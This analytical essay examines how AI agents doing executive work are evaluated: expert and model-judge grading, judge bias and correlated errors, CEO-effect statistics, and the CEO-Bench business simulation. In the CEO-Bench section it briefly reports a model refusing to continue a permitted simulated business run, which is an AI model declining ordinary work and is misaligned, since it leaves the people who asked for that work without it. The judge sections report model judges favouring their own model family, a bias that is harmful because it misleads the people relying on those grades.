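A model's overall GDPval score is much steadier than any single verdict because it averages over 220 tasks. Even if the nine comparisons on each task gave no more information than one, the standard error would be about 3.4 percentage points. GDPval can therefore rank models fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular piece of work is good enough to use, which is what a company relying on an agent for one large decision needs to know.

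In the 2025 results, experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the human professional's 47.6% of the time. Mercor's 2026 comparison gives 85.6% for Claude Opus 5 on the public tasks, but the two percentages may not come from the same kind of expert comparison.

Averaging experts' judgments doesn't remove the tastes they share, and a preference for good presentation seems to be one of them. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when it was given a prompt that mostly told it to check its formatting. Clients need legible slides, so some credit for presentation is fair, but that credit makes the win rate a worse measure of business judgment.

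### Written rubrics for model judges

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks of long professional tasks use a model judge with a rubric. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested whether it matters who writes the rubric. Agents turned design files into working web pages, and three model judges from different companies graded 92 of the runs. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The judges' average kappa was .46 with rubrics written by a model and .60 with rubrics written by experienced engineers.

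The experts wrote criteria that a judge can check in the record of the run, such as whether the agent created a file of colours and fonts before it built any components. This probably helped, but the comparison is imperfect. It included eight model-written rubrics and only four expert-written ones, and the two sets covered different things, so the experts may have chosen aspects of the work that are easier to judge.

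The method also has a drawback for work that resembles an executive's. The experts tell the agent how to do the job, and the rubrics then give marks for following that guidance, so an agent that found a better way of working could lose marks. This is tolerable for web pages, where experts largely agree on a good procedure, but there is no comparable procedure for deciding whether to close a plant.

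More worryingly, the model judges hardly agreed with a human expert about individual runs. Kappa between the expert and the models was .08 for the finished pages and .06 for how the agents had worked. They agreed more on averages, with both the expert and the models putting the Claude and OpenAI agents ahead of Google's. Only one expert made these comparisons, so the low figures may partly reflect that person's taste. Still, the judges' agreement with one another, a kappa of .60, did not guarantee that they were measuring what the expert cared about.

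*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement between a model judge and human labels, 96.86% on 732 items from 12 tasks. The exam gives agents sequences of five related professional assignments. People wrote the rubrics, in which each item has one expected outcome and names the evidence that would prove it. The judge uses tools to look for that evidence in the agent's files. In three separate gradings of 556 items, it changed its verdict on only three items.

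This result differs from GDPval's mostly because the judges answered a different kind of question. Judges can agree more easily on whether a spreadsheet contains a certain total than on which of two reports is better. The 96.86% also isn't corrected for chance agreement. If nearly all the items were passes, a judge that passed everything would score almost as well.

Small error rates add up, because an agent passes an assignment only if it passes every item, and assignments average 26.9 items. Suppose the judge wrongly failed 3.14% of correct items, independently. A perfect piece of work with 27 items would then pass only about 42% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the errors will be wrong passes and errors tend to cluster in the same assignments. But the 60 pieces of work in the validation sample averaged only 12.2 items each, less than half the benchmark's average.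 Comparing verdicts on whole assignments would be more informative than measuring agreement on items.

### Agreement is not validity

An exact rubric can direct a judge's attention to the wrong things. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines expert-written rubrics from GDPval and a benchmark of command-line tasks, and reports that 10 of 48 gave more weight to less essential criteria. An agent could fail the most important part of such a task and still score well, and judges who applied the rubric faithfully would agree on the score.

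The panel that decided which criteria were essential, however, was GPT-5.5 playing five expert roles for each task, such as a cardiologist and an auditor of clinical records. The finding may therefore show that 10 experts weighted their rubrics badly, or only that GPT-5.5 disagreed with them. Aich and colleagues cite Dhole and Agichtein's warning that agreement between judges does not establish validity, and the warning applies to their own panel too.

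Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the difference directly. They had five model judges from three companies grade text, then had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most. The procedure used no human ratings. As a control, the same model also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

On a set of news summaries, the targeted edits raised agreement among the judges from .577 to .646 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The control edits had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (rank correlation fell by an estimated .007, with a 95% interval for the change from −.037 to .021). On medical conversations and on chat responses, the targeted edits produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement.

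The likely explanation is that a model rewriting an ambiguous clause has to choose one meaning, and the judges then agree on that meaning whether or not the experts intended it. For example, someone who asks for a "sound" restructuring plan might mean one that saves money or one that keeps the best engineers. If the rewritten rubric specifies saving money, all five judges will score the plan on that, even if the person meant keeping the engineers. Han and Kim sensibly suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses and a small number of human labels to decide what they should mean.

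The preliminary tests also revealed a stranger kind of error. One criterion passes a response only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation, so anyone who saw only the scores would have counted the two judges as agreeing.

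### What model judges favour

Model judges tend to favour work by models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared panels in which each family judged the others, corrected for measurement error, and found this preference in all four families it tested. Much of the effect was related to how much probability the judging model assigned to the text. This suggests that judges prefer familiar writing, which they could do without recognising their own work.

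GDPval's automated grader, itself an OpenAI model, shows a similar pattern. It agreed with human experts less often when it graded the stronger OpenAI models. Experts also agree less with each other about good work, because it is harder to tell apart from a professional's. But the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was larger for OpenAI's models than for other companies', and the difficulty of the comparison doesn't easily explain that.

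The bias can be too small to change a ranking. In LH-Bench, the Claude judge scored Claude's agent 0.26 points above OpenAI's on a five-point scale. The GPT judge put the gap at only 0.10, and the Gemini judge scored the two almost equally. This pattern is consistent with a mild bias in the Claude judge toward Claude's agent. Yet the GPT judge also ranked Claude's agent above OpenAI's, and the Gemini judge ranked Google's agent last.

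Style can also bias a model judge. LH-Bench had agents make teaching videos and presentations as well as web pages. Human experts preferred OpenAI's and Google's agents equally often, each in 34.2% of their comparisons. The model judge preferred OpenAI's in 33.1% and Google's in 47.8%. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy. The judge was one of Google's Gemini models, so it may also have favored its own family, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

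In *JADE*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) take it as established that model judges favour longer answers. To reduce the effect of this bias when grading business reports on choosing suppliers, they also report the main score divided by the logarithm of the report's length. The penalty is small, since doubling a report from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) without changing its main score lowers the adjusted score by about 8%. It is also crude, because a report on ten suppliers may need to be longer than a report on two.

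Their other safeguard is a separate agent that searches the web to check the report's factual claims. Any conclusion that depends on a claim the agent can't support gets no credit. This should make it harder for a fluent but false report to score well, but it can't help much with claims about the future, such as how much a plant closure will save.

Judges can also be too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three model judges with human experts on 100 samples. When the experts failed a response on a rubric item, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they also failed many items that the experts had passed. If a judge is equally strict with every agent, the agents' ranking stays the same. But the pass rate could drop a lot on a benchmark that requires a response to pass every item, and a forecaster who treats that rate as a measure of ability would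 underestimate the agents.

### Do several model judges make different mistakes?

Using judges from several companies reduces favouritism toward any one family. Whether it reduces other errors depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same things. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of independent judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman-Brown formula, but here the correlation is between raters' mistakes, so estimating it requires a set of questions with known answers. Spearman-Brown uses the correlation between raters' scores, which also reflects what they get right together.

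Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. Ten judges made from five small open models had an average error correlation of .21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92% each, but their errors had a correlation of .56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 98% expected if their errors had been independent.

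This can easily mislead someone comparing two systems. Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant winner in 79% of their test comparisons on one group of questions when they treated every vote by the ten smaller judges as separate evidence, but in 52% when they counted each question only once.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that level of correlation, adding any number of similar judges would raise the figure only to about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.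 People's mistakes overlapped less, and the equivalent figure for them on the same questions was 5.8, although people had also supplied the correct answers.

The nine-judge panel scored 72.0%, barely ahead of its best member at 71.8%, and it did worse than its best member on two other sets of questions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the best single judge also did better than a vote of all three judges, agreeing with the human majority 75.3% of the time compared with 69.2% for the vote, though with 100 samples the difference could be chance.

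The rubric items in the Continual Learning Exam are more like real professional work. Zhao and colleagues' judge runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and they had two stronger systems, based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the same 732 items. Their published agreement rates imply that DeepSeek was wrong on 23 items, Claude on 20 and GPT on 33, with nine mistakes shared by DeepSeek and Claude, nine by Claude and GPT, and two by DeepSeek and GPT. If the errors were independent, each pair would have shared about one mistake.

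By these counts, a majority vote of the three would have been wrong on 16 to 20 items, which is little or no better than Claude alone. The numbers are small, and for some of the shared "mistakes" the models may have been right and the human label wrong. But even on items with a single checkable answer, the three judges, each from a different company, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

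Mixing very different models makes the judges more independent, but not always more accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, strong and weak models shared few errors, and adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strongest judges on their own, because the weak judges were wrong so often.

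It would probably be better to spend the money on having human experts label a small sample of the actual work, then check which judge or combination of judges comes closest to those labels. This is practical for checking a fund's share prices, because an accountant can establish the right answer. But experts can only offer opinions on whether to close a plant, and those opinions may also share a bias. If three models all approve the closure, nobody can tell from their votes alone whether the three judgments are independent.

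## Telling an executive's contribution from luck and circumstance

Profits don't depend on anyone's opinion of the chief executive, so using them avoids the problem of judges who share a bias. But Harley-Davidson's profits in 2018 depended on tariffs, recalls and American demand for motorcycles as well as on its chief executive. Judging an executive by profits therefore requires estimating what the same firm would have earned in the same years under someone else, which nobody can observe directly.

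### Splitting up the variation in profits

Researchers usually estimate how much chief executives matter in general. They take the yearly return on assets of many firms (profit as a percentage of the value of what each firm owns) and divide its variation among several sources. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) describes the procedure. Researchers first calculate an average for each calendar year, which accounts for booms and recessions. They then add averages for each industry, each firm and finally each CEO, noting how much more of the variation each step explains. The CEO effect is the additional share explained by the CEO averages.

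Suppose a firm usually earns 6%. Under one CEO it earns 9%, 10% and 8%, and under the next it earns 3%, 2% and 4%. If year and industry don't account for the drop, the procedure puts the first CEO three points above the firm's average and the second three points below. A sample with many such pairs will show a large CEO effect. In a typical result from 2007 that Quigley and Graffin quote, the year explained 3.6% of the variation, the industry 11.8%, the firm 19.1% and the CEO 13.4%, leaving about half unexplained.

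The estimated CEO effect depends heavily on the order of the steps. In Quigley and Graffin's own data, it is 18.0% when CEOs come last and 52.8% when they come first, because CEOs who come first also get the credit for anything permanently good about their firm or industry. Putting them last is more cautious, but it may understate the contribution of a CEO who permanently improves a firm, since part of that improvement raises the firm's average and the successors share the credit.

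### Random numbers have a CEO effect too

In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) found that the CEO effect, the share of variation in profits attributed to CEOs, was 17.7% in real data, similar to earlier studies. Fitza then replaced every firm's profits with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation, but kept the record of who ran which firm in which year. No CEO could have influenced these numbers, yet the procedure still produced an average CEO effect of 13.3% over 100 trials. Fitza concluded that a CEO effect of only 3.9% to 5.0% could be clearly distinguished from chance.

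The reason is that an average always fits the numbers it comes from. If a CEO serves for two years and the random profits happen to be 9% and 11%, that CEO gets an average of 10% and looks better than a predecessor who drew 3% and 5%. In random data, each extra average that the model can set freely picks up about the same small share of the variation. One CEO per firm doesn't count as extra, because once the firm's average is fixed, the last CEO's average follows from the others. So:

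CEO effect expected from chance ≈ (number of CEOs − number of firms) ÷ number of firm-years

Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with 3,627 CEOs, 1,399 firms and 20,348 firm-years. For CEOs, the formula gives (3,627 − 1,399) ÷ 20,348, or about 11%, and they found 11.0% in random data. The same arithmetic gives 5.8% for firms and 1.0% for industries, which also match their results.

Their figure is lower than Fitza's mainly because they left out CEOs who served for only one year, whose single result the model fits perfectly. When they put those CEOs back, the random data gave about 13.0%. They also noticed that Fitza reported only 2,634 CEOs for 1,425 firms, which can't be right if every firm in the sample had at least two, and they suspected a typing error. The formula suggests that 2,634 may instead be the number of CEOs beyond the first at each firm, because it is 13.3% of Fitza's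 19,746 firm-years.

Fitza subtracted the whole random-data effect from the real one, which removes too much. In random data, all of the variation is noise that the CEO averages can fit. In the real data, year, industry, firm and CEO together leave 44.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 82.0% in the random data, so each CEO average has only a little over half as much noise to fit. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance accounts for about 6 points of the 18.0% CEO effect, which leaves 12%. Adjusted R-squared, the standard correction for this problem, gives a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data.

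### Luck that lasts as long as the CEO

Quigley and Graffin prefer multilevel modelling, which estimates how widely CEOs vary instead of setting a separate average for each one. It attributes variation to CEOs only to the extent that a firm's results are more alike under the same CEO than under different ones. With this method, the CEO effect was 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in random data, so the method largely removes the statistical artefact.

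Fitza had also made a second objection, which the multilevel result does not answer. If a firm's good or bad luck lasts about as long as a CEO's tenure, any of these methods will attribute it to the CEO. Quigley and Graffin accept this and give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. Fitza maintained the original view in a 2017 reply in the same journal, describing the CEO effect in the subtitle as "mostly due to chance".

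Such luck always inflates the CEO effect if it is unrelated to skill, because it increases the variation among CEOs. Quigley and Graffin think it should roughly cancel out over many CEOs, because it can make a distinctive CEO look ordinary as easily as the reverse. This is true of individual CEOs but not of the variation among them. Suppose skill adds or subtracts two points of return, luck adds or subtracts three, and the two are unrelated. The four possible results are 5, −1, 1 and −5. Luck has made one good CEO look bad and one bad CEO look good, but it has also raised the variance from 4 to 13.

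The test with random numbers can't show how large this inflation is, because those numbers are independent from one year to the next, whereas real firms have good and bad spells. Suppose CEOs make no difference, but a firm's deviation from its normal profit has a correlation of .5 with the year before, .25 with the year before that, and so on. If two CEOs serve five years each, two years under the same CEO will have an average correlation of about .31, and two years under different CEOs about .08. A multilevel model would attribute the difference, 23% of the variation in these deviations, to the CEOs. This figure is close to 21.8% only because of the numbers chosen, but good and bad spells could clearly produce a sizeable CEO effect even if CEOs made no difference.

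An unpublished check by Quigley and Graffin is evidence against the idea that the CEO effect is all luck of this sort. When they matched CEOs with profits one year later, the effect rose slightly, but with a delay of two or three years it fell substantially. If the effect came only from ordinary good and bad spells, moving the boundaries between CEOs by a few years should make little difference, since the original boundaries would be no more meaningful than the new ones. Something does seem to change when a new CEO arrives, but the CEO might not be the cause, because boards often replace a chief executive after a bad run, and bad runs tend to end by themselves.

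### What a CEO's record says about the CEO

Even if the whole 21.8% is real, it is a share of the variation across a large sample, not the share of a firm's profit that a particular chief executive produced. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, the variance is 13.7 between CEOs and 32.0 from year to year under the same CEO. The variance between CEOs corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points of return on assets, which is large when the average firm earns about 4%.

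These variances can go into the formula for measurement reliability, with the CEO's lasting effect as the true score. If a board somehow knew exactly what to expect from the year, the industry and the firm, one year's profit would measure its CEO with a reliability of 13.7 ÷ (13.7 + 32.0), or .30. A five-year average would reach .68, slightly more reliable than one supervisor's rating of a manager. But suppose CEOs are responsible for only 4 of the 21.8 points, near Fitza's estimate, and the rest is luck that lasts throughout their tenure. The five-year figure then drops to about .12, and a longer record doesn't help much, because luck that lasts doesn't average out.

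A board that compares two CEOs can therefore easily see a difference that isn't there. With the same year-to-year variance, chance alone will make two equally good CEOs who each serve five years differ by almost three percentage points on average. To allow for this, a researcher can pick dates in the middle of long tenures, pretend that a new CEO arrived then, and measure how much profits differ before and after. Executives should get credit only if real CEO changes produce larger differences than these placebo changes. The placebo dates should follow bad results about as often as the real changes do, or a natural recovery will look like good management.

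Researchers can also test whether a CEO's average so far helps to predict the firm's profits in years held back from the analysis. It should help if CEOs differ in lasting ways, but if they don't, using it makes the forecast worse. If the average covers three years of pure noise, for example, using it instead of the firm's long-run average raises the variance of the forecasting error by a third. This test is less likely to give a false positive than a measure of fit, but a good spell that continues into the held-back years will still look like skill.

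### CEOs in hospital and managers chosen by lottery

A more direct approach is to find events that take a chief executive away from work for reasons unrelated to the business. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses hospital stays by the CEOs of 12,753 Danish firms. The same person runs the same firm before and after the stay, so the comparison doesn't depend on which firms attract which executives. Profitability and investment fell when CEOs were in hospital. The effects were larger for younger CEOs, in growing or family-controlled firms, and in industries that rely heavily on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives did not have the same effect on performance.

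This is much better evidence of cause than any division of variance, because a slump in demand doesn't usually cause a CEO to be hospitalized. (Stress from a failing business could, so the timing needs a close look.) But the study measures what a firm loses when its CEO is suddenly away, while boards mostly want to know whether this CEO is better than the one they could hire instead. A firm could suffer more from the absence of a mediocre CEO who insists on approving every invoice than from the absence of a very good one who has trained a capable deputy. Since Denmark is small, the sample must also consist mostly of fairly small companies, whose CEOs probably do more of the work themselves.

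Random assignment can help show which managers are better. In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, Weidmann and colleagues repeatedly assigned managers to different teams at random and measured each team member's individual skills. They used those skills alone to predict how well each team would do. They define a good manager as someone whose teams consistently do better than predicted. One strong result might come from a team that happened to get on well, but averaging across several teams reduces the effect of that kind of luck.

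"How Do You Find a Good Manager?" estimates that a good manager has about twice as much impact on a team's performance as a good worker. It also found that people who volunteered to be in charge did worse than people picked by lottery, partly because the volunteers were overconfident, especially about their social skills. This is a problem for ordinary studies of executives, which include only people who wanted the job and got it.

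The tasks in the experiment were short, however, so it did not measure how a manager's decisions turn out over years. No board would agree to have chief executives assigned at random to four successive companies, and even if one did, each company would be four or five years older by the time the next executive arrived. With AI agents, an evaluator can start each agent with the same company and repeat the test as many times as they are willing to pay for.

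### A company that can start again

In CEO-Bench, a test by Princeton researchers, an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes the set-up. The company, NovaMind, starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and customer support, and negotiates with large clients, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It can't directly see what customers want or how satisfied they are. Expenses are due immediately, but the revenue they generate arrives weeks later. Competitors raise customers' expectations, and the simulated economy goes through a business cycle. If the cash balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, the score is the cash left on day 500.

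Fixed rules calculate the results, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The researchers wanted to avoid a weakness they saw in Vending-Bench, an earlier test with a simulated vending machine. In that test, a language model plays the supplier, and an agent can gain from promises that a real supplier would not believe.

The Chinese news report 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) reprints the results from June 2026:

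| Model | Runs that went bankrupt | Best final cash | Mean days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 2 | $47.1 million | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 3 | $27.8 million | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $21.3 million | 334 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.42 million | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 3 | $0.39 million | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 3 | $0.10 million | 343 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0 of 3 | $0.09 million | 500 |
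| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 3 | $0.07 million | 282 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 215 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 3 | $0 | 154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 145 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | $0 | 114 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 28 |

A simple program without a language model ended with $15.8 million. In later results, which include GPT-5.6 Sol, every model ranked below that program. Stronger models have appeared since, so the rankings matter less here than how much we can conclude from a table like this.

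Final cash is an incomplete measure of performance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished their best runs with similar amounts, but Claude had let its customer base fall to zero partway through and turned to cutting expenses, while GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout. A buyer would surely pay more for GPT-5.5's company.

### What three runs can show

Three runs per agent are more than the single run we get with a human chief executive, but they are still very few. The clearest possible contrast in bankruptcies is three out of three against none out of three, as with Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.8. If the two agents were equally likely to go bankrupt, and three of the six runs ended in bankruptcy, there would be 20 equally likely ways to choose which three. In one of those, all the bankruptcies are Grok's, and in another they are all Claude's. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10,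 which doesn't meet the usual standard of 0.05. With four runs each, a split of four against none would give 2/70, or about 0.03.

Grok clearly did worse than Claude, even without a significance test, because its longest run lasted 37 days and Claude completed 500 days every time. A count of bankruptcies leaves out how long each run lasted. The number of runs matters much more for closer comparisons, such as Claude Opus 4.8 against GPT-5.5, where one agent had no bankruptcies and the other had two. If both agents were equally likely to go bankrupt, a split at least that uneven would happen 40% of the time.

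The table also contains at least one error or omission. If one of Kimi K2.6's three runs went bankrupt and the other two lasted 500 days, the failed run must have ended after about 29 days for the mean to be 343. The standard deviation would then be over 200 days, but 金融界 gives it as 110. Perhaps a run ended early for a reason other than bankruptcy, in which case the table should include that reason.

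Measures taken during a run can add evidence about skill. The researchers asked each agent every week to forecast its cash four weeks ahead, which yields dozens of observations from a run that has only one final balance. They also measured the share of each customer group's advertising budget that went to the most effective channel. An agent guessing among the five channels would put about 20% there, and most models did worse. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 outperformed the other models on both measures, which suggests that their success wasn't just luck. Two other measures are much weaker. The researchers judged planning by how often an agent wrote "if", and speed of adaptation by how soon "competitor" appeared in its files. An agent could score well on both by writing longer notes.

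### Reporting the best run

CEO-Bench's headline figure for each model is its best run, which favours erratic agents. If an agent succeeds one time in three, the best of three runs will be a success 70% of the time, and the best of ten will be a success 98% of the time. A cautious agent that always finished with $10 million would usually lose this comparison to one that made $25 million a third of the time and otherwise went bankrupt, even though the cautious agent earns more on average.

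GPT-5.5 is close to this example, since it went bankrupt twice and made $21.3 million once. Counting the bankruptcies as zero, its average was $7.1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 never went bankrupt, but The Decoder reports that only Claude Fable 5 finished above the $1 million starting capital in more than one run. Claude Opus 4.8's other two runs therefore ended with at most $1 million each, and its average was at most about $9.9 million. Three models' best runs beat the simple program's $15.8 million in June, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged well below that.

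Claude Fable 5 looks better on this measure. Its two complete runs ended with $47.1 million and just over $1 million, an average of over $24 million. But a third run stopped because the model refused to continue, and excluding it is like leaving a CEO's resignation out of the record. If that run counts as zero, the average could be as low as $16.0 million, barely ahead of the simple program. The Decoder also reports that some requests in the two complete runs went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The $47.1 million is therefore the result of both models' work, and the final balance doesn't show how much each contributed.

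This kind of selection also distorts the evidence on human executives, where it is harder to correct. The Decoder says the researchers cite Steve Jobs, who in 1997 cut Apple's products to a grid of four when the company was 90 days from bankruptcy. That may well have been excellent judgment, but it was also the most successful of the bold simplifications that heads of struggling companies made that year, and nobody has told the stories of most of the others. Correcting for selection is easy with agents, because whoever ran the test has a record of every attempt and can publish the average and the failures alongside the best result.

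### One market, run three times

All the runs in the June comparison used the same random seed, the number from which a simulation generates its chance events. Every agent started with the same company in the same market, which researchers can't arrange for real CEOs. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because no agent could win by getting an easier economy.

The drawback is that repeated runs show how much an agent's own behaviour varies, but not how well it would do under other conditions. If each market shifts an agent's score by some amount, and each run adds separate variation, then:

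variance of an agent's average = (variance between markets ÷ number of markets) + (variance between runs ÷ total number of runs)

Suppose the variance between markets and the variance between runs in the same market are both 9. The average of three runs in one market then has a variance of 9 + 3, or 12. With 300 runs in that market, the variance only falls to 9.03. With three runs, each in a different market, it falls to 3 + 3, or 6.

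Testing two agents in the same market removes some of the market's influence from the comparison, but the market may still suit one agent better than the other. An agent that spends heavily on growth should do well in a boom, while a cautious one may survive a recession that ruins its rival. Bandiera and colleagues make the same point about matching CEOs to firms. Other experiments with the simulation did vary the conditions. Removing the simulated competitor made the task much easier. In a 50-day version, GPT-5.5 made a profit, but Claude Opus 4.8 and all the other models did not. The ranking of agents can evidently change with the circumstances.

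A better design would run every agent three times in each of the same set of markets, say ten. The tester could then separate how good an agent is on average, how erratic it is, and which conditions suit it. Weidmann and colleagues did this with managers and teams, but markets have the advantage that they can be reset. The best run by Claude Fable 5 cost $386 in fees, so 30 runs would cost around $12,000 per model. That is expensive for a university laboratory testing a dozen models, but cheap for a company about to put an agent in charge of a real budget.

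Restarting also allows experiments that no one could carry out on a human executive. A tester can save the state of the simulated company on day 200 and give copies to several agents, which would show how much of the final result each had inherited. The tester can also replay a run with one decision changed to see what would have happened to NovaMind. A director of Harley-Davidson could only guess whether the company should have kept its Kansas City plant. The simulation's results hold for the simulated firm but may not carry over to a real one.

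### Compared with what?

An agent's contribution also depends on what would otherwise have run the company. In CEO-Bench the alternative is the simple program, which keeps its prices fixed, advertises to one group of customers and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The Decoder calls this comparison the most telling one. If a few fixed rules can earn $15.8 million in this market, an agent that earns $5 million hasn't shown much strategic ability, even though it has multiplied its starting capital by five.

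But the program had two advantages over the agents. The researchers tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed and kept the most profitable. The program also starts with information about which advertising channel works best for its customers, which an agent has to spend money to discover. A fairer comparison would choose the program's settings using one set of markets and test it against the agents in another. The program might still win, though probably by less.

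At the other extreme, the researchers estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion. Even $47.1 million is only 2% of that. The estimate assumes that the company reaches and keeps all 26 customer groups and charges each the highest price it will bear, and then subtracts roughly half for delays and other difficulties. No one has shown that an agent without inside knowledge could come close to that figure, so 2% shouldn't be read as a measure of how incompetent the agents are.

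An agent's circumstances also include its harness. Most runs used a plain harness that cleared the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and kept only its instructions and a memory file it could edit. When the researchers moved Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Code and GPT-5.5 to Codex, both took far fewer actions and did worse. In later tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse in these harnesses. The researchers suspect that the harnesses' built-in instructions, which are meant for software engineering, caused the worse results.

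An agent's harness, unlike a chief executive's office, is easy to swap while everything else stays the same. The same pattern in four models is fairly convincing evidence that the harness matters, but each model was moved only to its own developer's product. Testing whether the instructions are the cause would require changing only the instructions.

### From $47 million to $12.6 million

In later CEO-Bench results, Claude Fable 5's best run ends with $12.6 million, down from $47.1 million in the earlier results. Claude Opus 4.8 must have fallen too, from $27.8 million to below the simple program's result. Both sets report best runs, so a switch to averages can't explain the difference.

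A general change to the simulated market is also unlikely, because the simple program earns $15.8 million in both versions. If customers had become harder to please or advertising less effective, its earnings should have changed too. However, the program never negotiates with large clients, offers promotions or does market research. Changes to any of those parts, or to the agents' instructions, could have lowered the agents' scores without affecting the program's. Some requests in June were switched between two Claude models, which may also have made a difference, though it isn't obvious why using a weaker model for some of the work would raise the score.

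Or it may be chance. In June, the same agent in the same market could make $27.8 million in one run and no more than $1 million in the next. If Claude Opus 4.8 has a very good run one time in three, it will have none in three new runs about 30% of the time. The drop for Claude Fable 5 is just as hard to interpret because its June figure comes from only two complete runs. The researchers could check by running the new models' predecessors again on the June version of the simulator, which is possible only because the company and its market are software.

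## Results that arrive years later, and simulations used in their place

Nobody could rerun Harley-Davidson's plant closure, and its one result took years to arrive. The company expected the closure to pay for itself only six or seven years after the announcement. Boards rarely wait that long to judge a chief executive. A result that late would be even less useful to AI developers, who replace their models every few months. Both boards and AI developers have tried simulations instead.

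### Three spans of time

Work can be "long" because it takes a long time to do, because nobody checks it for a long time, or because its consequences take a long time to show. Suppose Harley-Davidson's analysts spent six weeks preparing the plant proposal and the board reviewed the project once a quarter. Management would have gone unchecked for up to three months at a time, and the consequences took six or seven years to show.

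Shortening one of these spans doesn't necessarily shorten the others. An agent might write the proposal in an afternoon, and the directors could ask for weekly reports, but the savings would not come any sooner. The directors would learn from the reports whether the machines had reached York on time, but not whether moving them was wise. By contrast, nobody may check a night supervisor's work for eight hours, even though a badly set machine produces scrap within minutes.

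Claims about agents often confuse how long a task takes a person, how long an agent can safely work alone, and how long a decision's results take to appear. The time horizon that the evaluation group METR reports for AI models, for example, measures only how long a skilled person would need for a task. An agent that can do six weeks' work isn't necessarily safe to leave alone for six weeks, and its ability to finish the work is little evidence of how its decisions will look in six years.

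### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst and management consultant, thought that a job's seniority could be measured by how long the person doing it works unchecked. He developed the idea at the Glacier Metal Company in London and set it out in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956). His "time-span of discretion" is the longest time a person could use slightly substandard judgment before their manager could be sure of it.

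To measure a job's time-span, an interviewer asks the manager, rather than the person doing the job, which tasks the job includes and how long it would take the manager to find out that each had gone wrong. The longest of these periods sets the job's level. In later versions, Jaques used the target completion time of the longest task. The lowest level covers time-spans of up to three months, and the boundaries between the higher levels are one, two, five, ten and twenty years. The heads of the largest corporations have time-spans of more than twenty years.

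The two versions of the measure can disagree, because a task's deadline isn't always the date when poor judgment comes to light. Harley-Davidson planned to spend two years on the consolidation, so if the project was complete when the machines were running in York, its time-span was about two years, which suits a middle manager. If it was complete when the savings had repaid the cost, its time-span was six or seven years, which puts it two levels higher.

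Jaques also claimed that people whose jobs have the same time-span privately name about the same salary as fair. Roy Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* (1971) tested this at an American company and found a correlation of .86 between time-span and the pay people thought fair. Critics such as the sociologist Alan Fox doubted that people carry a shared, unconscious standard of fair pay. Long projects, high rank and high salaries also go together in most companies, so the people Richardson studied may simply have been reporting what someone of their rank usually earns.

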